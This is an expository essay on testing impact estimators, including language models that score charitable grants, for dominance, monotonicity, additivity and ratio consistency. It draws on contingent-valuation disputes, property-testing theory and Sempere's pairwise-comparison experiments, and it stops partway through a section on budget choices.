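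Some failures are to be expected even from people who understand the question. The usual statistical model assumes that each option has a value to the respondent plus a random error. If the better option's value is higher by $d$, measured on the scale of that error, the chance of choosing the dominated one is

$$P(\text{dominated}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d}}.$$

The model predicts that about 5% of respondents will fail with a gap of 3, and about 38% with a gap of 0.5. Tervonen and colleagues compared such predictions with the actual failures. Significantly fewer people failed than predicted in seven tests, significantly more failed in two, and there was no significant difference in five. These results offer limited reassurance because the predictions ran as high as 49%. If a badly designed survey yields weights close to zero, the model predicts that people will choose almost at random, so even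 a high failure rate will rarely look excessive.

### Does a failure mean the respondent was wrong?

In 46% of the surveys with a dominance test, researchers excluded participants for failing it, alone or together with other tests. Lancsar and Louviere (2006) had already argued against deleting such answers in *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments*, because some may express valid preferences. Deleting them can therefore remove real information, bias the sample and weaken the statistics.

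Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, provided evidence for this by asking respondents to think aloud. Some people who failed the monotonicity test had made assumptions beyond what the survey stated, in particular that a more expensive medical test would be a better one. Choosing the expensive test makes sense under that assumption, because the respondent didn't see the two options as equal in quality.

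In their own experiment, Genie and colleagues offered 626 heart-failure patients a choice between two implanted devices and no device. The devices brought no benefit and carried a risk of death or complications, yet 340 patients (54%) chose one. The researchers then told a random half of these 340 that the device offered no improvement and could kill them, and let them choose again. Of those 170 patients, 71% still wanted a device.

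Misunderstanding can't easily explain why some patients persisted after such a blunt message. Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026) suggests they may have expected the device to help in ways the survey hadn't listed. Misunderstanding probably does explain some of the other patients' choices. In pilot interviews, three of six patients chose a device, then called the choice a mistake when asked about it.

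Tervonen and colleagues accept that a single dominance question shouldn't decide whom to exclude, but reply that the failure rate across all respondents is still useful, because an unexpectedly high rate points to a badly designed question or inattentive respondents. Both points seem right, and an example supports the first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents click at random on a question with two options, and 3% of the other 900 fail by mistake. About 50 random clickers and 27 attentive respondents fail, so attentive people make up about a third of the failures. Excluding everyone who failed would remove those 27 people and leave about half of the random clickers in the data.

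Jonker, Roudijk and Maas, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, tested dominance questions on four new surveys and found them unreliable for screening individuals. A statistic based on how well the fitted model predicts each person's choices did considerably better in all but one scenario and needs no extra questions.

Only part of the objection applies to impact estimators. Patients are the authority on what they prefer, but the number of deaths that 2,000 filters prevent is a matter of fact, so a lower score for more filters can't be defended as a preference. The score could still be reasonable if the estimator inferred facts that the description left out. For example, it might assume that a larger programme is more rushed, or that a cheaper filter is flimsier, and be right on average. Testers can address this by stating the relevant facts, such as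 that both programmes use the same filter and take the same time to roll out. If the estimator still scores the larger programme lower, it has either ignored the statement or made a mistake elsewhere.

### Scoring options one at a time

The health surveys show both options side by side, which makes dominance easy to spot. A foundation usually scores one application at a time, and people are much worse at spotting dominance when they judge options separately.

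Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked students what they would pay for a set of dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It therefore contained 31 intact pieces and everything in the smaller set. Some students saw only one of the sets, and others saw both:

| | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
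|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Students who saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

In another of his experiments, students who saw only one serving of ice cream were willing to pay $2.26 for seven ounces in an overfilled small cup or $1.66 for eight ounces in an underfilled large one. Students who saw both servings were willing to pay more for the eight ounces.

Hsee attributes this to people relying on whatever is easy to judge when they evaluate something alone. People can easily see that broken saucers are bad, but few know what 31 pieces of dinnerware are worth. People also often compare an item with others of the same kind. Students thought a friend more generous for giving a $45 scarf than a $55 coat when the shop's scarves cost up to $50 and its coats up to $500. A grant officer could make the same error by scoring an excellent small programme against other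 small programmes and a mediocre national one against other national ones.

Uncertain outcomes produce similar reversals. Hsee describes an experiment by Birnbaum and colleagues in which people could put a higher value on a gamble that paid $96 or nothing than on one that paid $96 or $24. In *The Uncertainty Effect*, Gneezy, List and Wu report that people valued a risky prospect below its worst possible outcome. The equivalent for the filters would be scoring a programme at 90 when it is sure to yield either 100 or 140.

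Hsee points out that no student strictly violated dominance in the dinnerware study, because different students priced the two sets and those who saw only one did not know the other existed. This reasoning does not apply to an estimator that a foundation uses to rank applications. If the foundation scores applications separately and funds the highest scores, it will fund the equivalent of the 24-piece set, even if no one would have chosen it in a direct comparison.

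So the tester should present options the way the funder does. With a language model, this means scoring each description in a fresh conversation. If both descriptions are in the same prompt, the model can compare them and adjust its scores, and the test may miss a fault that affects every real decision.

### How many comparisons reveal a fault

Computer scientists have worked out how many comparisons it takes to detect an estimator that is far from monotone. In the simplest version, a programme has $n$ yes/no features, each of which improves it when present (such as spare parts or a trained repair crew), and the estimator outputs only "fund" or "don't fund". With 20 features, there are about a million possible programmes and ten million pairs that differ in a single feature.

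In *Testing Monotonicity*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues (2000) analysed a test that takes a random programme, switches one random feature, and rejects the estimator if the programme with the extra feature gets "don't fund" while the one without it gets "fund". Pairs of programmes that differ in one feature are enough to expose any non-monotone estimator, because if adding several features turns "fund" into "don't fund", adding them one at a time must do so at some step.

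An estimator is $\varepsilon$-far from monotone if making it monotone would require changing its answers on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all programmes. A monotone estimator always passes the test. If an estimator is $\varepsilon$-far from monotone, at least a fraction $\varepsilon/n$ of the single-feature pairs violate monotonicity.

The proof repairs the estimator by switching answers. Go through the features one by one, and wherever a pair that differs in the current feature is a violation, swap its two answers. These swaps never increase the number of violations for any other feature, so once every feature has had its turn the estimator is monotone. Each swap changes two answers, and there are at most as many swaps as there were violations at the start. An estimator that needs many changes must therefore have had many violations. There are $2^n$ programmes and $n2^{n-1}$ pairs,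 so if the number of violations is $N$,

$$2N \ge \varepsilon\, 2^n, \quad \text{and hence} \quad \frac{N}{n 2^{n-1}} \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{n}.$$

The chance that $m$ random pairs all pass is then at most $(1-\varepsilon/n)^m$, which falls to about 5% when $m = 3n/\varepsilon$. For 20 features and an estimator 5% away from monotone, this takes 1,200 comparisons out of ten million.

The number has to grow with $n$ because a fault may involve only one feature. Suppose an estimator funds a programme exactly when the programme lacks spare parts. Half of its answers would have to change to make it monotone, but only pairs that differ in spare parts reveal the fault, and only one random pair in 20 differs in that feature. A tester who suspects a particular feature should test pairs that differ in it.

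By the calculation in the previous section, 300 passes with no failures put the violation rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. By the inequality above, an estimator with 20 features and a 1% violation rate could still need changes to as many as 20% of its answers to become monotone.

Dodis, Goldreich and colleagues (1999), in *Improved Testing Algorithms for Monotonicity*, extended the theory to features with several levels and to numerical scores. The number of queries they need is proportional to

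$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon} \log(\text{levels per feature}) \log(\text{possible scores}),$$

so moving from two possible answers to 1,024 possible scores multiplies it by ten.

These guarantees assume that the estimator always gives the same score to the same input and that every combination of features is weighted equally, including combinations no charity would propose. They also depend on how many scores would have to change, not by how much, so a one-point reversal matters as much as a 50-point reversal. With a noisy estimator, adding one small improvement may move the score by less than the noise. Adding several improvements at once makes the expected rise larger and easier to distinguish from noise, but a failure then can't be traced to a particular improvement.

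## Additivity and sensitivity to scale

An estimator that scores 1,000 filters at 120 healthy life-years and 2,000 filters at 121 passes the monotonicity check, even though it values the second thousand filters at only one healthy life-year. That check covers only the direction in which a score moves. Testers check additivity, which concerns how far the score should move, by comparing the score of a whole with the scores of its parts.

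Let $V(A)$ be the estimator's score for programme A on its own. The simple form of additivity is

$$V(A \text{ and } B) = V(A) + V(B).$$

Additivity holds for two programmes when neither changes what the other achieves, as with water filters in two distant districts. It is a soft rule because many programmes interact. Suppose 20 young children in a district would die in a year without help. Filters prevent a quarter of those deaths, and a handwashing campaign prevents a fifth of the deaths that remain. Alone, the filters would save five children and the campaign would save four. Together they would save eight, not nine, because the filters leave only 15 deaths for the campaign to reduce. Programmes can also reinforce each other. In a clinic with no electricity, a vaccine fridge and a generator may achieve nothing separately but a lot together.

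The chain form of additivity allows for all such interactions:

$$V(A \text{ and } B) = V(A) + V(B \text{ given } A)$$

Here $V(B \text{ given } A)$ is the score for adding B in a place that will get A anyway. In the example, the campaign saves three more children once the filters are there, and 5 + 3 = 8. The rule is hard because it follows from what the terms mean. If $W$ is the number of healthy life-years in the district under a given set of programmes, then

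$$W(A, B) - W(\text{none}) = [W(A) - W(\text{none})] + [W(A, B) - W(A)],$$

and $W(A)$ cancels. The same is true of expected values, as long as the estimator uses the same beliefs throughout.

Suppose A is the 1,000 filters, B is a handwashing campaign in the same district, and an estimator gives these four scores:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| $V(A)$: filters alone | 120 |
| $V(B)$: campaign alone | 90 |
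| $V(B \text{ given } A)$: campaign where the filters are coming anyway | 85 |
| $V(A \text{ and } B)$: both | 160 |

The separate scores add up to 210, which is 50 more than the score of 160 for both programmes together. Overlap between the programmes could explain that. But 120 + 85 = 205, which is still 45 too many, and overlap can't explain this gap because the 85 already excludes it. At least one of 120, 85 and 160 must be wrong. If 120 and 160 are right, the campaign adds 40, not 85.

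The tester can also check the chain in the other order. The filters should add 70 where the campaign is happening anyway, since 90 + 70 = 160. In *Contingent Valuation*, a 2005 handbook chapter reviewing survey methods, the economists Carson and Hanemann give a stylised example with air quality. One group of Chicago residents would pay $100 for cleaner air in Chicago and then $30 more for cleaner air in the Grand Canyon. Another group, asked in the reverse order, would pay $60 for the Grand Canyon and then $70 more for Chicago. Both orders total $130, so the chain form holds, even though the value of Chicago's air depends on the order of the questions. Adding the two values that came first, $100 and $60, would overstate the value of the package by $30.

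The description for $V(B \text{ given } A)$ should state that the district will receive the filters, not that it has working filters, because the 120 accounts for the chance that the filters fail. Noise also matters more here because the check combines three scores. If single runs have a standard deviation of 20, the gap has a standard error of about 35 with one run per score, so a gap of 45 is weak evidence. With eight runs per score, the standard error falls to about 12.

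The tester also has to ask for the three scores separately. If a spreadsheet computes $V(B \text{ given } A)$ by subtracting 120 from 160, the scores add up automatically, so passing the check is not evidence that the estimator is consistent.

### Splitting a total and counting effects twice

A tester can apply the same check to the effects of a single programme by asking for the total and then for each part. When people make these estimates, the parts often add up to more than the total. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that this happens because people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and a more detailed description usually seems more probable. For example, people tend to give "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" a higher probability than "death from an accident", although both describe the same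 event.

In the theory, each description $H$ has a degree of support $s(H)$, and the judged probability of $H$ as against an alternative $K$ is

$$P(H, K) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(K)}, \quad \text{with } s(H) \le s(H_1) + s(H_2)$$

when $H_1$ and $H_2$ are parts that together make up $H$. If "an accident" has a support of 2 and "any other cause" has 8, the judged probability of an accident is 20%. If naming the kinds of accident raises their support to 3, the probability rises to 27%. Naming the other causes would lower it again.

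Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%, even though people had no reason to take the digit as a hint about family sizes. The excess therefore doesn't depend on people taking the mention of drowning as a hint that drowning is common. *Support Theory* also reports that the excess is smaller when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, which is a reason to ask an estimator how many of 1,000 households will benefit instead of how likely each household is to benefit.

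An estimator with this tendency might score the filters at 120 as a whole, but give scores that add up to 180 when asked separately about child deaths, diarrhoea, medical bills, missed school days and parents' lost working time. The 180 could still be right, since the estimator may have left out school days when it gave the total. But if a foundation scores one application as a whole and another effect by effect, the second has an advantage unrelated to its merits.

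Double counting is harder to catch, because the lines of a table still sum to its total when the same benefit appears twice. Suppose an analyst adds a line to the filter table for "households have more to spend", worth $30,000 with a probability of 0.8. This is the same money that the households save on medical bills, but it raises the total from $120,000 to $144,000.

To expose the error, the tester needs to divide the effects differently. The tester could first describe a $30,000 fall in medical bills, then write a second version adding that the fall leaves households with $30,000 more to spend. Both versions describe the same effect, so both should contribute 24. An estimator that gives 48 for the longer one has counted the money twice.

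Funders can also count the credit for a programme twice. If one charity supplies the filters and another delivers them, and nobody else could do either job, each can truthfully claim that 120 healthy life-years would be lost without it. A funder who adds up the claims gets 240. The chain form avoids this because supplying filters that nobody delivers scores 0 and adding delivery scores 120, for a total of 120.

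### Surveys that value what nobody buys

Most of the evidence on whether people's valuations add up comes from disputes over oil spills. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the US government to write rules for assessing spill damage, and part of that damage was the value people place on wildlife and coastlines they will never visit. Purchases don't reveal that value, so economists use contingent valuation, which means surveying people about what they would pay to protect such things.

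The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) appointed a panel to decide whether contingent valuation was reliable. The panel wrote that "internal consistency is the least we would need", because the survey answers are so hard to verify in any other way (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993, *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*).

The panel was most struck by a result from Desvousges and colleagues, who asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. On average, people would pay as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. In the chain form, this means that once the first 2,000 birds are safe, saving another 198,000 is worth nothing. Kahneman had similarly reported in 1986 that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than the lakes in one region.

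Critics took such results to mean that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which doesn't depend on how many birds the programme saves. Defenders of the method replied that each additional bird may be worth less than the one before. Arrow and colleagues accepted that some decline was reasonable, but thought a fall to zero was hard to explain when people would pay a substantial sum for the first 2,000 birds.

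Another explanation is that respondents were thinking in percentages. The survey described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population, 20,000 as less than 1%, and 200,000 as about 2%. The last figure implies a population of about 10 million, so the true shares were roughly 0.02%, 0.2% and 2%. The wording hid most of this difference. A later version used 1% and 10% of the population, and Carson and Hanemann report that people would pay significantly more for the larger share. This suggests the flat result depended partly on the wording, though a significant increase could still be much too small.

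The panel decided to judge a survey unreliable if its answers did not vary adequately with the size of the damage. Economists call this check a scope test. The panel advised against asking each respondent about several sizes, because respondents would then produce the expected differences without their answers being any more realistic. Hsee found the same effect with dinnerware.

Researchers disagree about how often surveys pass. Carson and Hanemann cite reviews of studies that asked separate groups to value a smaller and a larger good. In most of these studies, respondents valued the larger good significantly more. A 2012 review by Desvousges, Mathews and Train found that only a little more than a third of studies passed, while others had mixed results. In *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), Whitehead, an economist who defends the method, objects to how that review sorted the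 studies. It counted one of his own papers as "mixed" because the paper reported several statistical models. It counted another as a pass, but a referee and an editor had made him and his co-authors remove the models that gave different results.

Passing the test also proves little by itself, since any significant increase is enough. Whitehead therefore proposed measuring the scope elasticity, which is the percentage by which the value rises when the quantity rises by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant $\beta$, the value is proportional to $q^\beta$, where $q$ is the quantity. Ten times as many birds are then worth ten times as much if the elasticity is 1, but only 58% more if it is 0.2. A collection of studies critical of the method used 0.2 as the minimum for a plausible result, a cutoff Whitehead considers questionable.

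### The adding-up test

In 1996, the economist Peter Diamond proposed a stricter test based on the chain form. In his example, one group values a partial cleanup of a polluted river basin in Montana, and another values a complete cleanup. A third group is told that the government is already committed to the partial cleanup and what it will cost them, and then values going from partial to complete. The first and third groups' values should add up to the second group's.

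Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran an adding-up test in 2015 using an earlier survey about a river and a lake in Oklahoma polluted by poultry litter. They had criticised that survey because they thought its values rose too little with the size of the programme. The original researchers, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misread their design.

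Respondents voted on whether the state should speed up recovery by treating the water with alum, a mineral salt. Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on “An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations”*, reproduces the wording. Under the whole programme, the river would return to its condition of about 1960 within 10 years instead of 50, and the lake within 20 years instead of 60. In one of the four parts, the river would recover in 10 years without the programme, and the programme would shorten the lake's recovery from 60 years to 50.

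The 980 respondents were in five groups, one for the whole and one for each part. Each respondent saw a single price between $10 and $405 and voted yes or no. To get an average value, the researchers used the share of yes votes at each price, after smoothing out any rises. For the whole programme, the shares were 68% at $10, 64% at $45 and $80, 50% at $125, and 45% at $205 and $405. Multiplying each share by the gap between its price and the one below gives

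$$10(0.68) + 70(0.64) + 45(0.50) + 280(0.45) \approx 200.$$

The results for all five scenarios appear in Whitehead (2017), *A Comment on “Reply to ‘On the adequacy of scope test results’”*:

| Scenario | Average value |
|---|---|
| First part | $187 |
| Second part | $97 |
| Third part | $144 |
| Fourth part | $181 |
| **Sum of the parts** | **$609** |
| **Whole programme** | **$200** |

The parts add up to about three times the whole. By subtraction, the last three parts should be worth $13 together, but the groups that valued them gave figures totaling $422.

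The calculation method made this failure more likely. It assumes that nobody would pay more than the highest price asked, so it could not value the whole programme above $405, even if every respondent had voted yes. The parts totalled $609, so no set of answers about the whole could have matched them. But the ceiling isn't the full explanation, because Whitehead also fitted a model without it, and the parts came to $1,114 against $434 for the whole.

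The data also had problems. More people voted for the whole programme at $80 (69%) than at $45 (61%), which suggests small samples or inattentive respondents. Whitehead found no significant difference between the parts and the whole in two of three alternative calculations, but one of those two valued the second part at minus $49, which implausibly implies that respondents would want compensation for a cleaner lake.

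Desvousges, Mathews and Train replied with a list of 12 mistakes. Whitehead concedes one of them. In his published comment, he had checked only whether the confidence intervals overlapped, and they can overlap even when the difference is significant. With a different method, he puts the value of the whole between $234 and $2,062, a range that includes the $1,114 for the parts. He concludes that the data can't show a failure. But an interval that wide can't show a pass either, because the whole could also be worth only about a fifth as much as the parts.

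Both sides had a stake in the outcome. According to Whitehead, BP funded the critics' work after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and he consulted for the state of Florida on its damage assessment for that spill.

### Which defences apply to an impact estimator

The Oklahoma survey also departed from Diamond's design by telling respondents who valued the second part that the river would recover soon, but not that they had already paid for its recovery. Whitehead argues that this matters because people may have a limited budget for environmental causes. A household that has set aside $200 might pay $187 for the first part alone or $181 for the fourth part alone, but never more than $200 for everything. That would produce roughly the pattern in the table without any inconsistency. Desvousges, Mathews and Train had simulated the effect of earlier payments and found it small, but their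 simulation used income, not such a budget.

A limited budget can't explain inconsistency in an impact estimator's figures, because the number of deaths that a handwashing campaign prevents doesn't depend on how much money the funder has left. Overlap between programmes is still a legitimate explanation, and Carson and Hanemann argue that it can be larger than intuition suggests when people can't choose how much of a good they get. In British data on food and clothing, a 1% rise in the price of food raises demand for clothing by only 0.21%. The same data imply that if everyone had to take 1% more food, the amount they would pay for clothing would fall by about 7%. The chain form allows for overlap of any size, so overlap can't explain a gap like the one between 205 and 160.

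The two economists also offer a counterexample to Diamond's test. A traveller would pay $50 for a shabby hotel room. If that room were already booked and its cost refunded, the traveller would pay $200 for a room in a luxury hotel. To pass the test, the traveller must be willing to pay $250 for both rooms. This follows from the other two answers, though it sounds absurd. If someone who already has the shabby room would still pay $200 to move, the luxury room must be worth $250 to someone with no room, and having the shabby room as well adds nothing. The $250 looks wrong only if one reads the $200 as the value of the luxury room on its own, which confuses the chain form with the simple form.

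Their practical objection is stronger. It is hard to get people to pretend they have already received one good and paid for it. People also often fail adding-up tests in experiments with ordinary goods and real money, so a failure may reflect how people value things in general rather than a fault in surveys.

A tester of impact estimators can answer each of the usual defences through the design of the descriptions:

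| Possible excuse for a weak response to scale | Design that removes it |
|---|---|
| The parts overlap, or each adds less than the last | Score each part with the earlier parts already coming |
| Paying for one part leaves less money for the next | Ask for healthy life-years, not willingness to pay |
| Percentages hide the difference in numbers | State both, and make both differ clearly |
| The larger programme seems less likely to go ahead | State the same chance of delivery for both |

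### Do language models respond to scale?

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had language models rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. The study presented each amount on its own and simulated 30 participants per model in each condition. In all nine models given further training after learning to predict text, the ratings flattened as the amounts grew. The fitted exponents, which play the same role as $\beta$ above, ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The largest amount is 60 times the smallest, so an exponent of 0.37 implies a 4.5-fold increase in the rating across that range, while an exponent of 0.01 implies an increase of only 4%.

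These ratings don't violate additivity, because £12 need not feel 60 times as good as £0.20. But similar ratings could mislead a foundation that asks a model to rate the impact of grants on a scale of feeling, or on any scale with a fixed top, and then treats the ratings as amounts. Suppose a model's scores for filter programmes rose with programme size to the power of 0.37. A programme ten times the size, at ten times the cost, would score only 2.3 times as high and look about a quarter as cost-effective, so the foundation would favour small programmes for no good reason.

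When models make choices about lives, the numbers involved affect those choices, at least in text. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on dilemmas in which acting would save some people and sacrifice others, with ratios from one saved for every ten sacrificed to ten saved for every one. As the ratio improved, the probability that Llama 3.2 90B would act rose from 0.1 to 0.6. When the researchers showed the dilemmas as images, the ratio often had less effect. Adding a caption's worth of detail to the text had made little difference, so extra detail alone doesn't explain the change. A model that responds well to numbers in a written grant application may therefore respond poorly to the same numbers in a chart.

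This experiment is closer to a monotonicity test than to an additivity test, because it measures how often a model acts, not how much it values each life. A direct test would ask the model to estimate healthy life-years for programmes of, say, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 filters, each in a fresh conversation. If the descriptions state that every filter goes to a similar household in a separate, similar village, and that the number of staff grows in proportion, the score should be proportional to the number of filters. The tester can plot the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the number of filters and check that the slope is close to 1.

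### Testing additivity at random points

Four sizes can't rule out errors at other sizes. In work first presented in 1990, the computer scientists Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how much a tester can learn from random ones. Their linearity test picks two inputs $x$ and $y$ at random and checks whether

$$f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).$$

The test assumes that inputs wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that $x + y$ is as random as $x$ and $y$. An additive function always passes. If a fraction $\delta < 2/9$ of random pairs fail, some exactly additive function $g$ differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $2\delta$ of the inputs.

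The proof constructs $g$ from the estimator's outputs. For each $x$, $g(x)$ is the most common value of $f(x + y) - f(y)$ over all $y$. When $\delta$ is below 2/9, this value occurs for more than two-thirds of the values of $y$, and one can show that $g$ is additive. In that case, wherever $f(x)$ differs from $g(x)$, the check fails for more than half of the values of $y$. If $f$ and $g$ differ on a fraction $d$ of inputs, at least $d/2$ of all pairs fail, so $d$ is at most $2\delta$.

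As with the other checks, if 300 random pairs produce no failures, $\delta$ is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The estimator then agrees with some additive function on at least 98% of inputs. Unlike the number of comparisons for monotonicity, the number of pairs needed doesn't grow with the number of features, because each random pair varies all the features at once.

Real programme sizes don't wrap round, and real scores rarely add up exactly because they contain rounding and noise. Later researchers extended the test to ordinary ranges of numbers and to scores that are only approximately additive. The test is still useful only where the true effects should add up, because it would wrongly reject a perfect estimator of programmes that overlap.

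Even a perfect result shows only that the estimator is close to some additive function, which may not be the right one. An estimator that scores every programme at zero would pass, as would one that gives every programme twice its correct score. Detecting the doubling would require a programme whose true effect is known.

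## Transitivity and agreement between ratio comparisons

A foundation that only has to choose between grants may need only the ratios between programmes' scores, which stay the same if every score is doubled. Instead of asking the estimator for scores, it can therefore ask which of two programmes does more good, or how many times as much good one does as the other. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) points out that such comparisons are also more concrete than asking for the value of one item alone.

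If each programme has one true score, true comparisons must be transitive, meaning they cannot form a cycle. For example, if filters do more good than deworming, and deworming does more good than cash grants, then filters must do more good than cash grants. If an estimator gives the first two rankings but ranks cash grants above filters, a foundation's choice will depend on the order in which it compares the programmes. A foundation that compares filters with deworming, then the winner with cash grants, will fund cash grants. If it compares deworming with cash grants first, it will fund filters.

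An estimator that gives each programme a single number passes the transitivity check automatically, because a ranking by those numbers can't contain a cycle. The check is useful only when the estimator compares programmes directly with each other.

If the estimator has compared every pair and declared no ties, testers can check for cycles by looking only at groups of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument applies to longer cycles. Picking the winner of each comparison at random produces cycles in 25% of groups of three on average, so an estimator with that cycle rate is no more consistent than guessing.

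### When ratios have to multiply

Suppose an estimator judges programme A to be 3 times as good as B, B to be 4 times as good as C, and A to be 5 times as good as C. The ranking is transitive, but the ratios disagree. Going through B makes A 12 times as good as C, not 5 times. The usual measure of the disagreement is the gap in logarithms:

$$\ln 3 + \ln 4 - \ln 5 = \ln\frac{12}{5} \approx 0.88$$

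Logarithms turn the multiplication along a path into addition and give an error the same size in either direction. True ratios have a gap of zero along every path.

As with other violations, the gap doesn't show which judgement is wrong. The closest set of consistent ratios on a log scale spreads the gap equally over the three judgements, changing each by a factor of about 1.34. A becomes 2.24 times as good as B, B 2.99 times as good as C, and A 6.69 times as good as C. If the original A-to-C ratio of 5 was right, this adjustment has made that ratio less accurate.

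A full set of comparisons contains many such checks. Ten programmes form 45 pairs, and nine well-chosen comparisons are enough to put all 10 on one scale. Each of the other 36 can then be checked against that scale. *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making* (García-Zamora, Labella and Figueira, 2025) lists the effort of making so many comparisons and the risk of inconsistency among the limits on the use of pairwise comparison.

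### Saaty's consistency ratio

The best-known summary of such contradictions comes from Thomas Saaty, who developed a decision method based on tables of pairwise comparisons in the 1970s. The example gives this table, where each entry says how many times as good the row's programme is as the column's:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| **C** | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1 |

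If A were 12 times as good as C, the scores 12, 4 and 1 would fit the whole table. Multiplying row A by those scores would then give 1 × 12 + 3 × 4 + 12 × 1 = 36, which is 3 times A's score, and the other rows would also give 3 times their own scores. In general, a consistent table of $n$ programmes multiplies the scores by exactly $n$. For an inconsistent table, the corresponding multiplier, its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$, is greater than $n$. Saaty's consistency index measures the excess:

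$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n - 1}$$

For three programmes, $\lambda_{\max}$ depends only on the factor by which the two routes disagree. Here that factor is 2.4, so

$$\lambda_{\max} = 1 + 2.4^{1/3} + 2.4^{-1/3} \approx 3.086 \quad \text{and} \quad CI \approx 0.043.$$

The consistency ratio divides this index by the average index of tables filled in at random. For three programmes, published values of that average range from 0.5 to 0.6, so the ratio here is about 0.08. Under Saaty's rule of thumb, a ratio of up to 0.10 is acceptable, so the table passes even though its two routes from A to C differ by a factor of 2.4. It would fail only if the routes differed by a factor of more than about 2.7.

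The main criticism is that a low ratio doesn't show that the priorities are right. Replacing the 5 with 12 reduces the ratio to zero, but it stays at zero if someone then inverts every judgement, so that the best programme comes last, or squares every judgement, so that A is 144 times as good as C.

Asking people to revise their tables until they pass a consistency check can make their judgements less accurate. Suppose A is 3 times as good as B and 5 times as good as C, so B is 5/3 times as good as C. Someone who judges the first two ratios correctly but says B is 4 times as good as C could make the table consistent by changing the 5 to 12. The table would then have two wrong judgements instead of one.

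### Sempere's experiments with research and grants

In one experiment by Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, six researchers compared the value of 15 pieces of research, ranging from a wiki stub to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*. They used an app that showed two items at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app's sorting method made cycles impossible, but the ratios could still be inconsistent. One researcher's chain of comparisons implied that an item was 400 times as valuable as another, but their direct comparison put the ratio at 33. For another researcher, two ways of linking the same pair of items gave ratios of 10 and 50,000.

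Moss reanalysed the data by fitting one scale to each researcher's answers. If $d_{ij}$ is the stated ratio of item $i$ to item $j$, and $\beta_i$ is the logarithm of item $i$'s value, the model is

$$\ln d_{ij} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \sigma\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error and $\sigma$ measures how badly the researcher's answers fit together. For five of the six, $\sigma$ was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer missed the researcher's own best-fitting scale by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. With an error of 0.87 in each comparison, the gap around a group of three has a standard deviation of about 1.5, or a factor of 4.5. The gap of 0.88 in the earlier example would be unremarkable for these researchers.

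The sixth researcher's $\sigma$ was 2.22, although Sempere had considered this person the most consistent. Most of the difference came from a few extreme answers, and removing four of them reduced $\sigma$ to 0.87. A single figure can't distinguish an estimator that is slightly inconsistent everywhere from one that is occasionally far off, so a tester should also report the largest gaps.

Despite these contradictions, the researchers' fitted scales were similar, with an agreement score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Each scale averages over many comparisons, which cancels some of the noise. But even with all six researchers pooled, the 95% confidence interval for Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference paper.

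Moss advises people not to aim for consistency when they answer. If someone works out each new ratio from earlier ones, the answers will be consistent, but the new ratios will add no information and an early mistake will spread to the rest. The same goes for a language model that can see its previous answers.

Sempere then tested whether a person would reach the same values with two different methods. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), researchers valued nine grants from a large US funder, giving a 90% interval for each ratio. They used both the app and a tree, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant in its category and each reference grant with a year of a well-known researcher's work.

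Five people completed both methods, giving 45 pairs of intervals, and in 19 pairs (42%) the intervals did not overlap. If two intervals for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one of them misses the true value. Well-calibrated 90% intervals each miss 10% of the time, so at most 20% of pairs should fail to overlap. The 45 pairs aren't independent, but the result supports Sempere's impression that the intervals were too narrow. He also suspects that some participants were estimating a grant's expected value and others its actual value.

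Sempere showed the participants both sets of estimates and asked for a best guess, then held an hour-long discussion and asked again. Their final estimates mostly agreed. He treats this as weak evidence of accuracy, since people may converge because of social pressure, and suggests checking the result against a separate group. Agreement between people also doesn't show that each person had become more consistent. In the final round, participants divided about 100 units of value among the grants, and such numbers always fit one scale.

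He concluded that comparisons are useful for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but that important decisions need an explicit model of how a grant leads to impact. Such models can contain mistakes too. His example for a grant to Oxford University multiplies three probabilities by a five-point rise in the chance of a good outcome, which gives 0.16%. He reports 0.081%, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50% chance. Readers can check the steps of an explicit model, which they can't do with an intuitive ratio.

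### Choices from budgets

An estimator can also reveal a ranking by spending money. Suppose a funder twice gives an estimator $100 to divide between water filters and bed nets, at different prices:

| | Price of a filter | Price of a net | Choice | Cost of the other day's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
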